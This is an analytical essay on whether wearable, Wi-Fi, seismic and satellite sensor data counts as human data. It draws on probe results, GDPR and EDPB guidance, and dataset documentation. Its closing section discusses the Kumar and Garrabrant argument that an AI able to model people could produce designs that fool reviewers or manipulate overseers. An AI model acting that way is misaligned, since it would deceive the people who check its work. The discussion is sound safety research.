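To test the model, Narayanswamy and colleagues froze it and averaged each person's embeddings over many days. They also calculated how much the embeddings varied from day to day, and reduced the result to 50 numbers. They then trained linear probes to predict 35 properties of 13,985 Americans from three studies, and tested each probe only on people who weren't in its training data.

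The table compares the largest version of SensorFM, which has 111 million weights, with three alternatives. The first is a probe that received only a person's age, sex, body-mass index and race. The second received daily summary statistics of the same 34 signals. The third is the smallest version of SensorFM, which has 139,000 weights and was trained on less data. The scores for age and weight are correlations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation, and the others are AUROCs.

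| | Age, sex, BMI and race | Summary statistics | Smallest SensorFM | Largest SensorFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Weight | | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Has a job | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Smokes | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Depression, by questionnaire | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Diagnosed with high blood pressure | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Pre-diabetes, by blood test | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

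The largest model's predictions of age were off by 3.9 years on average, compared with roughly ten years if it had guessed the average age for everyone. Its predictions of weight were off by 9.5 kilograms. Sex wasn't among the 35 properties, but a two-dimensional map of the embeddings showed clear patterns by gender.

The score for having a job is perhaps the most surprising, since no sensor on the wrist measures employment. Age, sex, BMI and race predict it poorly, so the embeddings must contain other information that helps predict it, probably about daily routine. People with jobs tend to get up at similar times from Monday to Friday and later at weekends, which affects both the average embedding and its variation between days.

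These embeddings may contain information about the watch as well as the wearer's body and routines. The training data came from more than 20 watch models with different sensors, and the pattern of missing signals can reveal which model someone owns. The largest SensorFM predicted with an AUROC of 0.81 whether someone was on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. Part of that result may arise because people with less money buy cheaper or older watches. Testing the probe separately on owners of each watch model would show how large that part is.

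### How much simple averages reveal

Resting heart rate changes with fitness, and heart rate variability falls with age, so even a few averages contain some information about the wearer. The summary statistics in the table are the closest test of this. For each signal, the team calculated 20 statistics, including the average, the spread, and the size and timing of the daily rhythm. They then reduced the resulting 680 numbers to 50, as they had done with the embeddings.

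The embeddings did better than the summary statistics on 34 of the 35 properties, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. The correlation from summary statistics varied enormously between the five test groups for age but hardly at all for weight, although the statistics and almost all the people were the same. The fitting for age probably failed in at least one group, which would make the average correlation of 0.66 too low. Reducing the statistics to 50 numbers may also have discarded useful information, since the reduction keeps the combinations that vary most between people, whether or not they relate to age.

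Averages seem to compare best with the embeddings when predicting illness. For high blood pressure, the statistics scored 0.75 and the largest SensorFM 0.79, a difference that could easily be due to chance with only 360 people in the test. For pre-diabetes, the statistics did better than the embeddings. Much of what the embeddings reveal about illness may also come from age and weight. Age, sex, BMI and race alone give 0.76 for high blood pressure, and adding them to SensorFM's embeddings didn't improve its score, as we'd expect if the embeddings already encode most of that information.

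The embeddings did clearly better than both the statistics and the four facts on jobs and smoking, though only about 120 people in the smoking test smoked. Here the model seems to extract something that a summary of each signal on its own misses, such as how several signals change together over the day.

### More people or a larger model

Narayanswamy and colleagues report no results for an untrained SensorFM, but they trained every size of the model on four amounts of data, and comparing those versions is a partial substitute. The table shows the average scores on all 35 properties.

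| People in the training data | Smallest model, AUROC | Largest model, AUROC | Smallest model, correlation | Largest model, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.664 | 0.634 | 0.386 | 0.314 |
| 50,000 | 0.663 | 0.692 | 0.390 | 0.480 |
| 500,000 | 0.663 | 0.746 | 0.371 | 0.608 |
| 5 million | 0.663 | 0.752 | 0.402 | 0.612 |

Trained on data from 5,000 people, the largest model predicted hidden readings for new people less accurately than filling every gap with an average value. Its embeddings still gave an average AUROC of 0.634, about half as far above chance as the best model's. Probes can therefore recover a good part of what they find in SensorFM from a model that predicts poorly, presumably because the 34 input signals already contain so much information about a person. The rest, including most of the accuracy for age and weight, comes from training on many people.

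The smallest model gained almost nothing from a thousand times as many people, so it evidently lacks the capacity to store more. The largest gained a lot up to 500,000 people and very little after that. Liu and McDuff write that the curve "shows no sign of saturating", but they mean the curve along which both the model and the data grow. At the largest size tested, the number of people no longer seems to be the main limit. (The gains of 9% and 21% in their summary are differences of 0.09 in AUROC and 0.21 in correlation.)

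Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models*, object that earlier results on scale came from uniform hardware worn in the same place on the body. The objection only partly applies to SensorFM, because its training data came from watches released between 2012 and 2024. But those watches were all made by Google or Fitbit and worn on the wrist.

SensorFM's predictions also show that it captures patterns in what people's bodies do over a day. When the team hid the last three hours of a recording, the model predicted them with about a third less error than filling in the average. This doesn't show that the model uses anything like age to make these predictions. Swapping the age information between the embeddings of a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old would test whether it does.

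### The seven-day week in a sensor

Unlike a heart-rate monitor, an electricity meter outside a block of flats records only the effects of what the residents do. Its readings rise when they get up, fall when they leave and rise again when they cook. Similarly, a seismometer picks up vibrations from traffic, and an air-quality sensor beside a road measures more exhaust during the rush hour.

People cause only part of the daily rhythm in such data. Sunlight affects air chemistry and the use of heating, so a network could learn a 24-hour cycle in a place without people. A weekly rhythm is much better evidence of human activity, because sunlight and weather don't follow a seven-day cycle. If a sensor's readings reliably follow a weekly pattern, the cause is almost certainly people's working week or machines set to follow it.

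Suppose a roadside sensor reads 10 at eight every weekday morning and 4 at the same time on weekends. A predictor that ignores the day of the week does best by predicting the average, which is (5 × 10 + 2 × 4)/7 = 8.3. Its average squared error is then (5/7) × 1.7² + (2/7) × 4.3², or about 7.3. Tracking the day removes this error, but the predictor needs either the date or a long enough memory to do so. Thursday and Friday mornings are equally busy, yet only Friday is followed by a quiet day. To tell them apart from the readings alone, the predictor has to keep track of how many days have passed since the last weekend. A model that received only 24 hours of readings at a time could not learn this unless it was also given the day of the week, as SensorFM is.

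A model that tracks the week in this way has learned about a human habit, but it doesn't have to represent the people who have it, just as the room's motion sensor didn't have to distinguish a resident from a cat. Its internal state might represent only that there have been four loud days so far and that one more is coming.

### When people stopped moving

The 2020 pandemic lockdowns were an unplanned test of how much of the signal in seismometers comes from people. *Global quieting of high-frequency seismic noise due to COVID-19 pandemic lockdown measures* (Lecocq, Hicks and colleagues, 2020) compared seismic noise around the world before and during the restrictions. High-frequency noise fell by up to 50% and stayed low for months, the longest and clearest such drop on record. The drop was largest at instruments near the surface in populated areas, but it was also measurable many kilometres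 away and hundreds of metres underground.

At a station where the noise halved, at least half of it must normally have come from activities that stopped. If the figure refers to the amplitude of the vibrations, those activities produced at least three quarters of the energy, because energy grows with the square of the amplitude. Both figures are minimums for the human share, since people still drove lorries and ran factories during the lockdowns.

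Seismologists built these instruments to record earthquakes and usually treat human vibrations as a nuisance. Lecocq and colleagues point out that weak natural signals were easier to detect during the quiet months. But if a network were trained to predict the next minute of a city seismometer's recording, training would reward it for predicting human vibrations, because traffic would cause much of the variation and earthquakes would be rare and hard to predict.

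The experiment is in a way cleaner than filtering people out of photographs, because the instruments and the ground stayed the same while people's behaviour changed. Lecocq and colleagues also found that the noise closely followed independent measurements of how much people moved around. They conclude that seismometers could be used to estimate human activity in real time. Their study covers only the recordings, though, and doesn't show how much of this information about people a trained encoder would keep.

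### Satellite images and a warning from random features

*A Generalizable and Accessible Approach to Machine Learning with Global Satellite Imagery* (Rolf, Proctor and colleagues, 2020) examines how well a single set of image features can predict conditions on the ground. The study used 100,000 daytime images from the continental United States. Each image covered about one square kilometre with 256 by 256 pixels, so a pixel was about four metres wide, too coarse to show a person.

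Their method, MOSAIKS, doesn't train an encoder at all:

1. It cuts thousands of small patches at random from the images.
2. It slides each patch across every image and measures how similar the patch is to each position.
3. It averages these similarities over the image, which gives one number per patch and 8,192 numbers per image.
4. A linear regression then learns, from labelled examples, to predict a property such as population density from these numbers.

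*Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (2023) describes such features as a wide, shallow network with random, fixed weights. These weights contain somewhat more information than ordinary random weights because the patches come from real satellite images and so resemble roofs, fields and roads, but they aren't improved by training.

On new images, the regression explained 72% of the variation in population density, 85% in night-time lights, 53% in road length and 45% in average income. Rolf and colleagues also trained a standard image network separately on the labels for each task, and it did only four percentage points better on average. A much larger network, trained on ordinary photographs and then frozen, did far worse than the random features on all seven tasks. It had learned to handle changes in distance and viewing angle, which are rare in satellite images.

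Population density can therefore be decoded from a satellite embedding even when training did not put it there, which is a more extreme case than most of the untrained encoders discussed earlier. The information is in the texture of the image. Dense housing has many small edges and few large green areas, and a linear regression can learn from the labels how texture relates to density. Using only 200 of the 8,192 features preserved more than half of the predictive power on every task.

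Income is harder to predict. Predicting it took far more labelled examples than predicting the other properties, except house prices, and more than half of its variation remained unexplained. Rolf and colleagues suspect that the rest depends on things satellites cannot observe, such as school districts and taxes. The networks they compared had trouble with the same properties, which fits this explanation.

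### What AlphaEarth encodes

Brown, Kazmierski and Pasquarella (2025) describe AlphaEarth Foundations, a far more elaborate model that combines measurements from many sources, places and times into an embedding for each location and year. They have released embeddings of the whole planet for 2017 to 2024, and other researchers have since tested what information about people they contain.

AlphaEarth may not have been trained only on sensor data, because the "multiple sources" described in the paper need not all be sensors. If a land-use map served as a training target, for example, the model would also learn from people's judgements about what counts as a city or a field. The tests below therefore show what can be decoded from the embeddings, but they are weaker evidence about what a model would learn from satellite images alone.

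*Earth Embeddings Reveal Diverse Urban Signals from Space* (2026) used AlphaEarth and two other satellite models, Prithvi and Clay, to predict 14 properties of neighbourhoods in six American metropolitan areas. The table shows the share of variation that each model explained for some of these properties.

| | AlphaEarth | Prithvi | Clay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 48% | 39% | 37% |
| Median household income | 44% | 31% | 21% |
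| Petty crime | 37% | 18% | 33% |
| Share of people who cycle | 16% | 10% | 7% |

AlphaEarth did best on obesity, where it explained 69% of the variation, and Prithvi explained 67%. Satellites can't measure obesity directly, so the embeddings probably describe the kind of neighbourhood, such as its density, greenery and house sizes, and obesity rates differ between kinds of neighbourhood. Cycling may depend more on things that are hard to infer from buildings, such as how many students live in the area.

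AlphaEarth's 44% for income is almost the same as the 45% that MOSAIKS reached with random features. The comparison is loose, because MOSAIKS predicted average income for squares across the country, while the newer study predicted the logarithm of median income within cities. Still, the 44% is no evidence that AlphaEarth's training taught it anything about wealth. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to test random features on the same neighbourhoods.

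Population density is the property most directly about people, but it is hard to predict outside the United States. In *Application and Validation of Geospatial Foundation Model Data* (2025), AlphaEarth explained 53% of the variation in population density in a test set from Malawi, and 16% of the variation in malaria rates. The study also tested interpolation from surrounding places, a baseline that every map should be tested against. Neighbouring districts tend to be similar, so a model can score well by recognizing roughly where a place is. Embeddings made from mobile-phone records predicted population density better than interpolation did, but no better than the other embeddings, even though phone records come much closer to recording people directly.

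*AlphaEarth distinguishes cities but compresses urban variation* (2026) tested the embeddings on 1,000 urban areas in 162 countries. Probes for building height and volume worked several times better in new places than a probe for population density. This suggests that AlphaEarth mainly encodes what people have built. To estimate population from buildings, a probe has to learn how many people live in a building of a given size, which differs between countries. For example, a four-storey house might hold one rich family in one city and twelve poor families in another.

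The same study used probes to predict four degrees of urbanization, from the edge of a city to its centre. The probes identified the two extremes but failed on the two classes in between. They failed in the same way when the researchers trained and tested them on different parts of the same cities, so differences between countries can't be the only reason.

### One person or many

The sensors in this section differ mainly in how many people contribute to one reading. Suppose a meter measures the total electricity use of N homes. In the evening, each home uses half a kilowatt more than usual, and each also independently deviates up or down by about one kilowatt. The shared rise adds up to 0.5 × N kilowatts, while the separate deviations partly cancel out and add up to only about √N kilowatts.

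With 1,000 homes, the evening rise is 500 kilowatts and the random deviations come to about 32 kilowatts, so the meter clearly shows the residents' common habits. But if Anna switches on a two-kilowatt kettle, it adds only a sixteenth of the usual random deviation, and no model could find it in the total. On a meter for her home alone, the same kettle is twice the usual deviation and easy to notice. An electricity meter can therefore record a population or a household, depending only on where it is installed.

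The difference remains even when the scores are similar. SensorFM's correlation of 0.81 for body-mass index means it explains about 65% of the variation between people, while AlphaEarth explains 69% of the variation in obesity between neighbourhoods. A probe can estimate Anna's body-mass index to within about three points from SensorFM's embedding of her data. From AlphaEarth's embeddings, a probe might estimate that 40% of the people in her neighbourhood are obese and 20% in the next one, but the best guess for any single resident of either would still be "not obese".

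## What counts as training data about humans

The recordings from Anna's watch are clearly data about a human. A satellite image of her neighbourhood is harder to classify, because it shows no people but helps predict how many residents are obese. The classification can determine whether a developer has to ask people for permission, tell them who else will receive the data, or treat a finished model as containing information about them.

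A developer could use one of three criteria:

- Content: data are about humans if they show people or contain their names.
- Cause: data are about humans if people affected the readings.
- Inference: data are about humans if somebody can work out facts about people from them, or from a model trained on them.

### Four kinds of data

| | Content | Cause | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs without people (PASS) | No, apart from a few missed cases | Yes | Mainly about the photographers |
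| Wi-Fi recordings from a home | No | Yes | Yes, about the residents |
| Watch recordings | Debatable | Yes | Yes, about the wearer |
| Satellite images with four-metre pixels | No | Yes | Yes, but mostly about groups |

The photographs that Asano and colleagues filtered for PASS are almost free of humans by the content criterion but not by the cause criterion, because people built the streets and kitchens in the pictures and decided where to point the camera.

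Someone can infer more about people from PASS if we count the information attached to its pictures as well as the pictures themselves. The pictures' licence requires credit, so the dataset records who took each one. About 552,000 of the 1.4 million pictures (38%) also have a location attached. Someone who finds dozens of located pictures by the same photographer might work out where she lives. The encoders received only the pixels, which shows that a dataset can contain information about people that never reaches the model.

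In the Wi-Fi case, the content criterion gives the wrong answer. Nobody can see a person in a grid of signal strengths, but a classifier can use the grid to tell whether someone is home and what they are doing. The criterion depends on what people can recognize by eye, and a trained classifier can recognize much more. The criterion can fail even for photographs. Asano and colleagues decided against simply blurring people because others may still recognize a blurred person from the surroundings, or find the original photo with a reverse image search.

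We could repair the content criterion by counting everything that a classifier can recognize, but that would make it the same as the inference criterion. Watch recordings raise the same problem. They contain measurements of somebody's body, such as heart rate and skin temperature, but no face or name. Even so, probes on SensorFM's embeddings can estimate the wearer's age from these measurements.

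The cause criterion, by contrast, is too broad. It includes all four cases, but it would also include data from a city seismometer, an air-quality sensor and even a thermometer on a remote mountain, since people have warmed the climate. Because it includes nearly everything, it can't help a developer decide which datasets need special care.

Counting data as being about humans only if people cause a large share of its variation wouldn't solve this. Over a year, the weather causes most of the variation in a weekend cottage's temperature readings, but the few evenings when the heating comes on show when somebody was there, which would be useful to a burglar.

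That leaves inference, which fits our judgements about these cases best but needs two clarifications. We have to specify whether the inferred facts must concern an individual, since facts about a neighbourhood are different from facts about Anna. We also have to distinguish between what somebody infers from the data and what they add from other sources. A classifier can learn to recognize Anna with an encoder trained on PASS, but the information about her comes from the labelled photographs of her, so PASS still isn't data about Anna.

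### A question that developers answer too early

Many developers first have to decide whether their data is about people when they fill in a form. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* that every dataset should come with written answers to a standard set of questions. One question is "Does the dataset relate to people?" Creators who answer no may skip the rest of that part of the form.

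In the part on what the dataset contains, answering no would let the dataset's creators skip questions about sensitive information and about whether anyone could identify individuals, directly or in combination with other data. The same yes-or-no question appears in the part on data collection, where answering no lets them skip questions about whether people knew about the recording, agreed to it, and can withdraw their consent.

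The order of these questions is a problem for sensor data. A developer who sees no people in Wi-Fi recordings and answers no to the first question will never reach the one about indirect identification, which could have shown that the first answer was wrong. Gebru and colleagues worded their questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, but the first is a yes-or-no question, and it doesn't define "relate".

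*A Capability Maturity Model for Urban Dataset Meta-data* (2024) later kept the shortcut. It covers data about cities, where people often affect the readings without appearing in them. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) also restates the questions that apply only to data relating to people.

Gebru and colleagues recommend that developers read all the questions before collecting any data, and expect them to adapt the questions rather than treat them as a checklist. A developer who follows this advice would probably notice the problem with Wi-Fi, but one who fills in the form after collecting the data, in order to publish it, might not.

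The EU has a separate form for developers of general-purpose AI models, who must publish a summary of their training content. The form, a European Commission template, sorts the content mainly by source, such as public datasets, licensed collections, websites and the developer's own users. A list of sources can help someone find out whether a developer copied her website, but it doesn't show who was in range of a sensor. The requirement also probably wouldn't cover a Wi-Fi encoder with five million weights, which would hardly count as a general-purpose model.

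### Who can identify the person

Article 4 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The information must therefore relate to a person, and somebody must be able to identify that person.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, published a draft interpretation of both conditions in July 2026. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect.

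- Content means that the information describes somebody's characteristics or actions, as a medical record or a video does.
- Purpose means that somebody uses the information, or probably will, to evaluate or influence a person. A car's service record relates to the mechanic if his employer uses it to check how productive he is.
- Effect means that using the information could lead to different treatment for a particular person. A taxi company might collect its cars' locations to plan better routes, but the same data show when each driver takes a break.

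Under this notion of content, data can relate to people who aren't visible in it. The EDPB writes that information may relate to someone even if the link becomes clear only after further processing. Wi-Fi recordings of a home therefore relate to its residents. A coarse satellite image normally wouldn't relate to anyone in particular, but if a tax office used it to look for undeclared barns, it would relate to the barns' owners.

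A reading isn't data about a person just because that person caused it. An engineer's decisions affected every photograph of her bridge, but a photograph is data about her only if somebody uses it to judge her work.

Identifying a person means distinguishing her from others in some context, so that she can be treated differently. It doesn't require her name. In the EDPB's example, several people on a street wear black suits and several have dogs, but only one person in a suit is walking a dog. In a home with two residents, a single difference can be enough, such as which of them leaves at eight. If only one person lives there, anyone who knows the address can infer from "someone is home" that she is home, without distinguishing her from anybody else.

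Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, whether a person is identifiable depends on the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use to identify them. According to the EDPB, this excludes methods that are impossible, that the law effectively prevents, or that would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. But it includes hiring an expert, and the EDPB expects AI agents to make identification cheaper. Recordings can therefore become personal data years later, even if nobody has changed them.

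The answer can also differ between two organizations that hold the same file. *EDPS v SRB*, decided by the Court of Justice of the EU in September 2025, concerned comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed bank. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, had replaced the commenters' names with codes and passed the comments to a consultancy. As the EDPB summarizes the ruling, data can be personal for an organization that can identify the people and anonymous for one that can't. The agency still had to inform the commenters of the recipient, because the comments were personal data for the agency when it collected them.

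For Wi-Fi, this means a company that installs sensors in homes holds personal data, because it knows the addresses. A university that receives five-second clips without addresses might not. But if it publishes the clips online, it also has to consider neighbours, former partners and anyone else who could combine them with what they already know.

Details that seem harmless can help identify people. If the five homes that match in AM-FM and CSI-Bench are the same homes, a reader can link recordings from the two datasets by floor area and layout, without an address. The EDPB has a separate test for such links between datasets, because each new link can add the detail that identifies someone.

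Under the US Common Rule, which covers federally funded research on people, whether someone counts as a human subject also depends partly on who holds the data. The rule defines a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information through interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator obtains, uses or generates. Researchers who put routers in people's homes and ask them to note when they sleep are therefore studying human subjects. Another team that later downloads the recordings has no contact with the residents, so it is studying human subjects only if it could readily find out who they are.

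### An attempt to change the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to change the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarizes the proposal, the deciding factor would be whether a specific organization can identify the person with the means it is likely to use. The Commission presented this as following recent rulings. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) disagreed in a joint opinion in February and urged lawmakers not to adopt the change, because it would go beyond the rulings and narrow the protection considerably. (The EDPS, the European Data Protection Supervisor, oversees the EU's own institutions.)

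The governments of the member states then moved away from the proposal, agreeing on 21 October 2026 on a negotiating position that keeps the current definition and adds a new Article 25a on when data with codes instead of names are personal. None of this is law yet, according to *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a November summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The European Parliament still has to agree on its position before negotiations can begin, and EU leaders want to finish all the simplification packages by the end of 2027.

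Commentators disagree about whether the governments have really kept the definition. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports an analysis by the privacy group noyb, which found that user IDs and IP addresses would regularly fall outside the GDPR. Lewis Silkin sees the new article as a clarification that reflects *EDPS v SRB*. Both can be partly right, because the wording of the definition would stay the same but a rule on identifiability can change how much data it covers. For sensor data, the dispute mostly concerns companies that receive recordings without knowing whose home they come from. A company that installed the sensors itself would hold personal data under either reading.

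### When a model contains data about a person

A trained model may itself count as data about the people it learned from. Under Opinion 28/2024, a model can be treated as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about "individuals whose personal data were used to develop the model" and the chance of obtaining such data by querying it are both insignificant (EDPB, 2024).

An encoder trained on PASS isn't personal data about Anna, because she isn't in the training data. This is true even if someone uses the encoder to build a classifier that recognizes her. The photographs of her and the classifier's predictions about her are personal data, but neither is part of the encoder.

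If Anna was in the training data, we need a way to find out whether an inference about her depends on her own recordings. The 2026 guidelines suggest a comparison. Let D be the original data, D′ the same data without anything relating to Anna, A the process that turns data into a model, S a property of Anna, and K whatever else the person making the inference knows. If

P(S | A(D), K) = P(S | A(D′), K)

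then the model reveals no more about Anna than it would have revealed if she had never taken part. The inference comes from what people like her have in common.

The guidelines illustrate this with a bank whose old loan records show that people with certain attributes often fail to repay. The bank applies this pattern to a new customer and concludes that she is a high risk. That conclusion is personal data about her, but the old records aren't, because she never appeared in them.

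SensorFM would probably pass this test for most facts about most people. It learned from five million wearers, so a version trained without Anna should estimate her age from her watch data about as well. Leaving someone out could make a larger difference if they are one of only a few wearers with a particular medical pattern.

The comparison is also a removal experiment like the one with PASS, but it removes one person instead of everyone. It is a stricter test of learning than a comparison with an untrained encoder because it checks whether the model learned something from a particular person.

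AM-FM's training data came from only 11 homes, so its developers could train 11 more encoders, leaving out a different home each time. Doing the same for each of five million people would hardly be practical. The developers would have to remove whole homes because residents share their recordings. When two residents are both in the kitchen, the router measures the combined effect of their bodies, so nobody can delete one person's part and keep the other's. Each watch recording belongs to one wearer, so one person's data can be removed separately.

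A model can also reveal that someone's data was used to train it. In the EDPB's example, anyone who can infer that Alex was in a rowing club's dataset knows that he is a member. A Wi-Fi encoder might fill gaps more accurately in recordings from homes it trained on, so someone with a new recording from Anna's home could use this to guess that she had participated. That could be serious if the study was about dementia.

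The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation are still a draft, so the details may change. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* reports that the consultation ran until 30 October 2026.

### Does sensing without cameras preserve privacy?

Zhu and colleagues call Wi-Fi sensing "privacy-preserving" in the summary and conclusion of their AM-FM paper, but they also report identifying users with an AUROC of 0.996. Their impact statement mentions benefits to humanity but no risk to privacy. Elsewhere, they make the narrower claim that Wi-Fi preserves visual privacy, which is true but doesn't cover most of what the sensors reveal.

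There is a reasonable case for the broader claim. Wi-Fi recordings contain no images, so a thief can't use them to publish pictures of a resident in the shower. An employee who opens the file by accident learns nothing. Identifying residents requires labelled examples of each person, and the results are much worse when there are few. Zhu and colleagues' adapted encoder reached an AUROC of only 0.797 with 25 examples per person, and 0.858 with 50.

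If the near-perfect score came mostly from recognizing rooms, the classifier also couldn't follow a participant to a friend's house or pick her out in a shop. That would reassure someone who worries about being tracked across a city.

The need for labels protects people less than it seems to. Twenty-five examples of a few seconds each take only a few minutes to record. A router can also supply labels itself, because it tracks which phones are connected. If Anna's phone disconnects at eight, she has probably left. The EDPB says that a device's hardware address can identify its user. Labels are therefore easy to get for whoever controls the router, though not for a stranger outside.

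An observer can also combine many recordings. Suppose a classifier can tell Anna from Ben in a short recording with 70% accuracy. If its errors were independent, a majority vote over 25 recordings would be right about 98% of the time. Errors from the same evening resemble each other, so the improvement would be smaller, but a router that runs all year can collect recordings from many evenings.

The argument from labels also weakens as the technology improves, because an encoder that needs fewer labels to detect falls can probably identify residents with fewer labels too.

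Many harms don't require identifying anyone. Occupancy data is enough for a burglar who wants to know whether a house is empty, or for an abusive partner who already knows who lives there and wants to know when the victim goes out and whether anyone visits.

In some ways, Wi-Fi sensing intrudes more than a camera. It works in the dark and through walls, so one device can cover several rooms and perhaps part of the flat next door. People recognise a camera and can turn it to the wall, but a visitor can't tell that a smart plug is recording her, so she can't object unless someone tells her.

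Whether the privacy claim is true depends on what the sensor is compared with. If a family wants to know whether a grandfather has fallen in the bathroom, a Wi-Fi sensor is far better for his privacy than a camera, but it still gives him somewhat less privacy than no sensor. Describing it as a sensor that "reveals less about appearance than a camera" would be accurate and would warn people that it still reveals when they are home.

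### What developers could write down

Developers can document a dataset without first settling on a criterion for whether it relates to people. They can instead answer questions about facts that they know or can find out. The answers below are for an invented Wi-Fi dataset.

| Question | Example of an answer |
|---|---|
| Where did the sensors stand, and how far did they reach? | A router in the hall and a smart plug in the bedroom. They also picked up movement in the flat next door. |
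| Who was in range, and did they know? | Two residents agreed in writing. About ten visitors saw a notice at the door. The neighbour wasn't told until later. |
| What did the developer store along with the readings? | The time of each reading. Phone addresses for a week, then deleted. |
| How did the developer choose sensors and recordings? | Left out two devices that didn't respond to movement. |
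| Which human properties did the developer test for, and how? | Presence and activity, with a linear probe in new homes and an untrained encoder for comparison. |
| Which properties did nobody test for? | Identity, sleep and illness. |

Zhu and colleagues already give some of this information for AM-FM, including the types of devices, the number of participants and the number of sensors running at once in each home. Gebru and colleagues' form also has a question about the apparatus or sensor used for collection. The main addition would be the sensor's range, because it can include people outside the intended group. A car's scanner records people on the pavement, and a watch may pick up something about whoever shares the wearer's bed.

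Readers can judge the tests only if the developer reports the type of probe, the number of labels, the baseline, and how it divided people and homes between the training and test sets.

A list of what nobody tested for is also useful, because someone who downloads the dataset to detect falls might otherwise assume it reveals nothing about sleep, when the developer never checked.

Some of these details are safer in a private record than on a public page, because an exact floor area, a list of devices and the dates of a holiday could together identify a particular home. A developer could keep the exact details for auditors and publish ranges, such as "a house of 1,500 to 2,000 square feet". The residents should be able to see both versions.

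## Whether withholding human data keeps a model from modelling people

Keeping people out of training data can protect their privacy. Some AI safety researchers think it may also make a system less able to deceive people, because the system would know little about them. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant asked their field to put more effort into safe AI that works without models of humans. They had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future system that could do most kinds of intellectual work. By human models, they mostly meant models of what people prefer or approve of, learned from what people say, do or rate highly. A Wi-Fi encoder that detects breathing is far from being AGI or modelling what people prefer. But if leaving out text and labels were enough to stop a model from representing people, developers would have an easy way to build the kind of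 AI Kumar and Garrabrant want.

### Designs that only look good

Suppose engineers ask an AGI to design a mass-transit system for a new city. They aren't sure the AGI is safe, so they first run it on data from invented cities, including some very odd ones. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting figures and arguments. Should the engineers now use the AGI for the real city?

Kumar and Garrabrant would trust an AGI's designs more if it had no model of humans. Engineers can check only whether a design looks good to them. A system that can predict their judgement may find designs that win approval without being good, especially if such designs are easier to produce than good ones. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests. The higher the student's score, the less can be inferred from it about how well the student knows the subject.

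Some invented numbers show what the argument depends on. Suppose the engineers accept 90% of good designs. A system without a human model produces good designs 30% of the time, and 10% of its bad ones happen to fool the engineers. The probability that an accepted design is good is then

P(good | accepted) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.79

If a second system uses a human model to make 80% of its bad designs convincing, the probability falls to 0.33. But knowing about people should also help a system design good transit, since people use it. The second system would be as trustworthy as the first if 77% of its designs were good. The question is therefore whether knowing about people improves a system's designs more than it improves the system's ability to mislead, and Kumar and Garrabrant offer only an intuition about that.

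They also admit that avoiding human models wouldn't remove the problem. If the engineers keep adjusting the system until it stops producing designs they reject as strange, they may select a version that fools them. But they would adjust it only now and then, whereas a system trained on human approval adapts to that approval at every training step.

### Bugs and manipulation

Developers with a correct theory of safe AI could still make a programming mistake, and the harm it does may depend on what the system knows. A bug that reverses the objective of a puzzle-solving system makes it fail at puzzles, but the same bug in a system designed to satisfy human preferences makes it do whatever people want least. Even if a system correctly cares about human values, other people can try to control it by threatening what it cares about.

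Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about manipulation. A system with a good psychological model could work out which mistakes its overseers will make and what they will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small error in building a system that models people could produce one that manipulates them.

They also speculate about two other risks. A detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system that learns to predict people, who pursue goals, might develop parts that pursue goals of their own. They think human modelling makes the second only slightly more likely.

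### Human models that nobody intended

Kumar and Garrabrant don't consider these arguments decisive, and they list several difficulties. It is hard to describe a useful task completely without relying on a system that understands what people mean. Even a perfect theorem prover wouldn't by itself lead to a future that people want. For some tasks, imitating human thinking may work best.

The main difficulty with sensor data is that a system may learn about people without anyone intending it to. A transit problem contains information about when people travel and how far they are willing to walk. Even an abstract puzzle reveals something about its designer. The problem is greater with sensor data, because people affect the readings of electricity meters and seismometers even though these instruments don't record them directly.

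Kumar and Garrabrant suggest virtual environments generated by a program as an example of training data that would avoid much of this. They expect a system trained there to be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on text and video made by people. Raw sensor data fall somewhere in between. Nobody wrote the readings from Anna's hallway to communicate anything, but they record her walking through it, whereas a generated environment contains traces only of its programmers.

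### What overseers would give up

In 2021, Garrabrant discussed the proposal with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Eli Tyre moderated the conversation, which Bensinger (2021) published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*.

Shah stood by his earlier written objection that avoiding human models makes a system less useful. He thinks of information about what people want as bits, each of which halves the set of behaviours a system might adopt, so ten bits leave one behaviour in 1,024. The most useful systems take in many such bits and interpret them correctly, but a system with enough of them understands people well. Developers who avoid human models would therefore have to accept weaker systems while competitors built stronger ones. Shah thinks this could work with very strong global coordination, or if a single developer got far enough ahead to stop everyone else,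 which he considers unlikely. Even then, the developer's system would have to help without being able to predict how society would respond to its plans.

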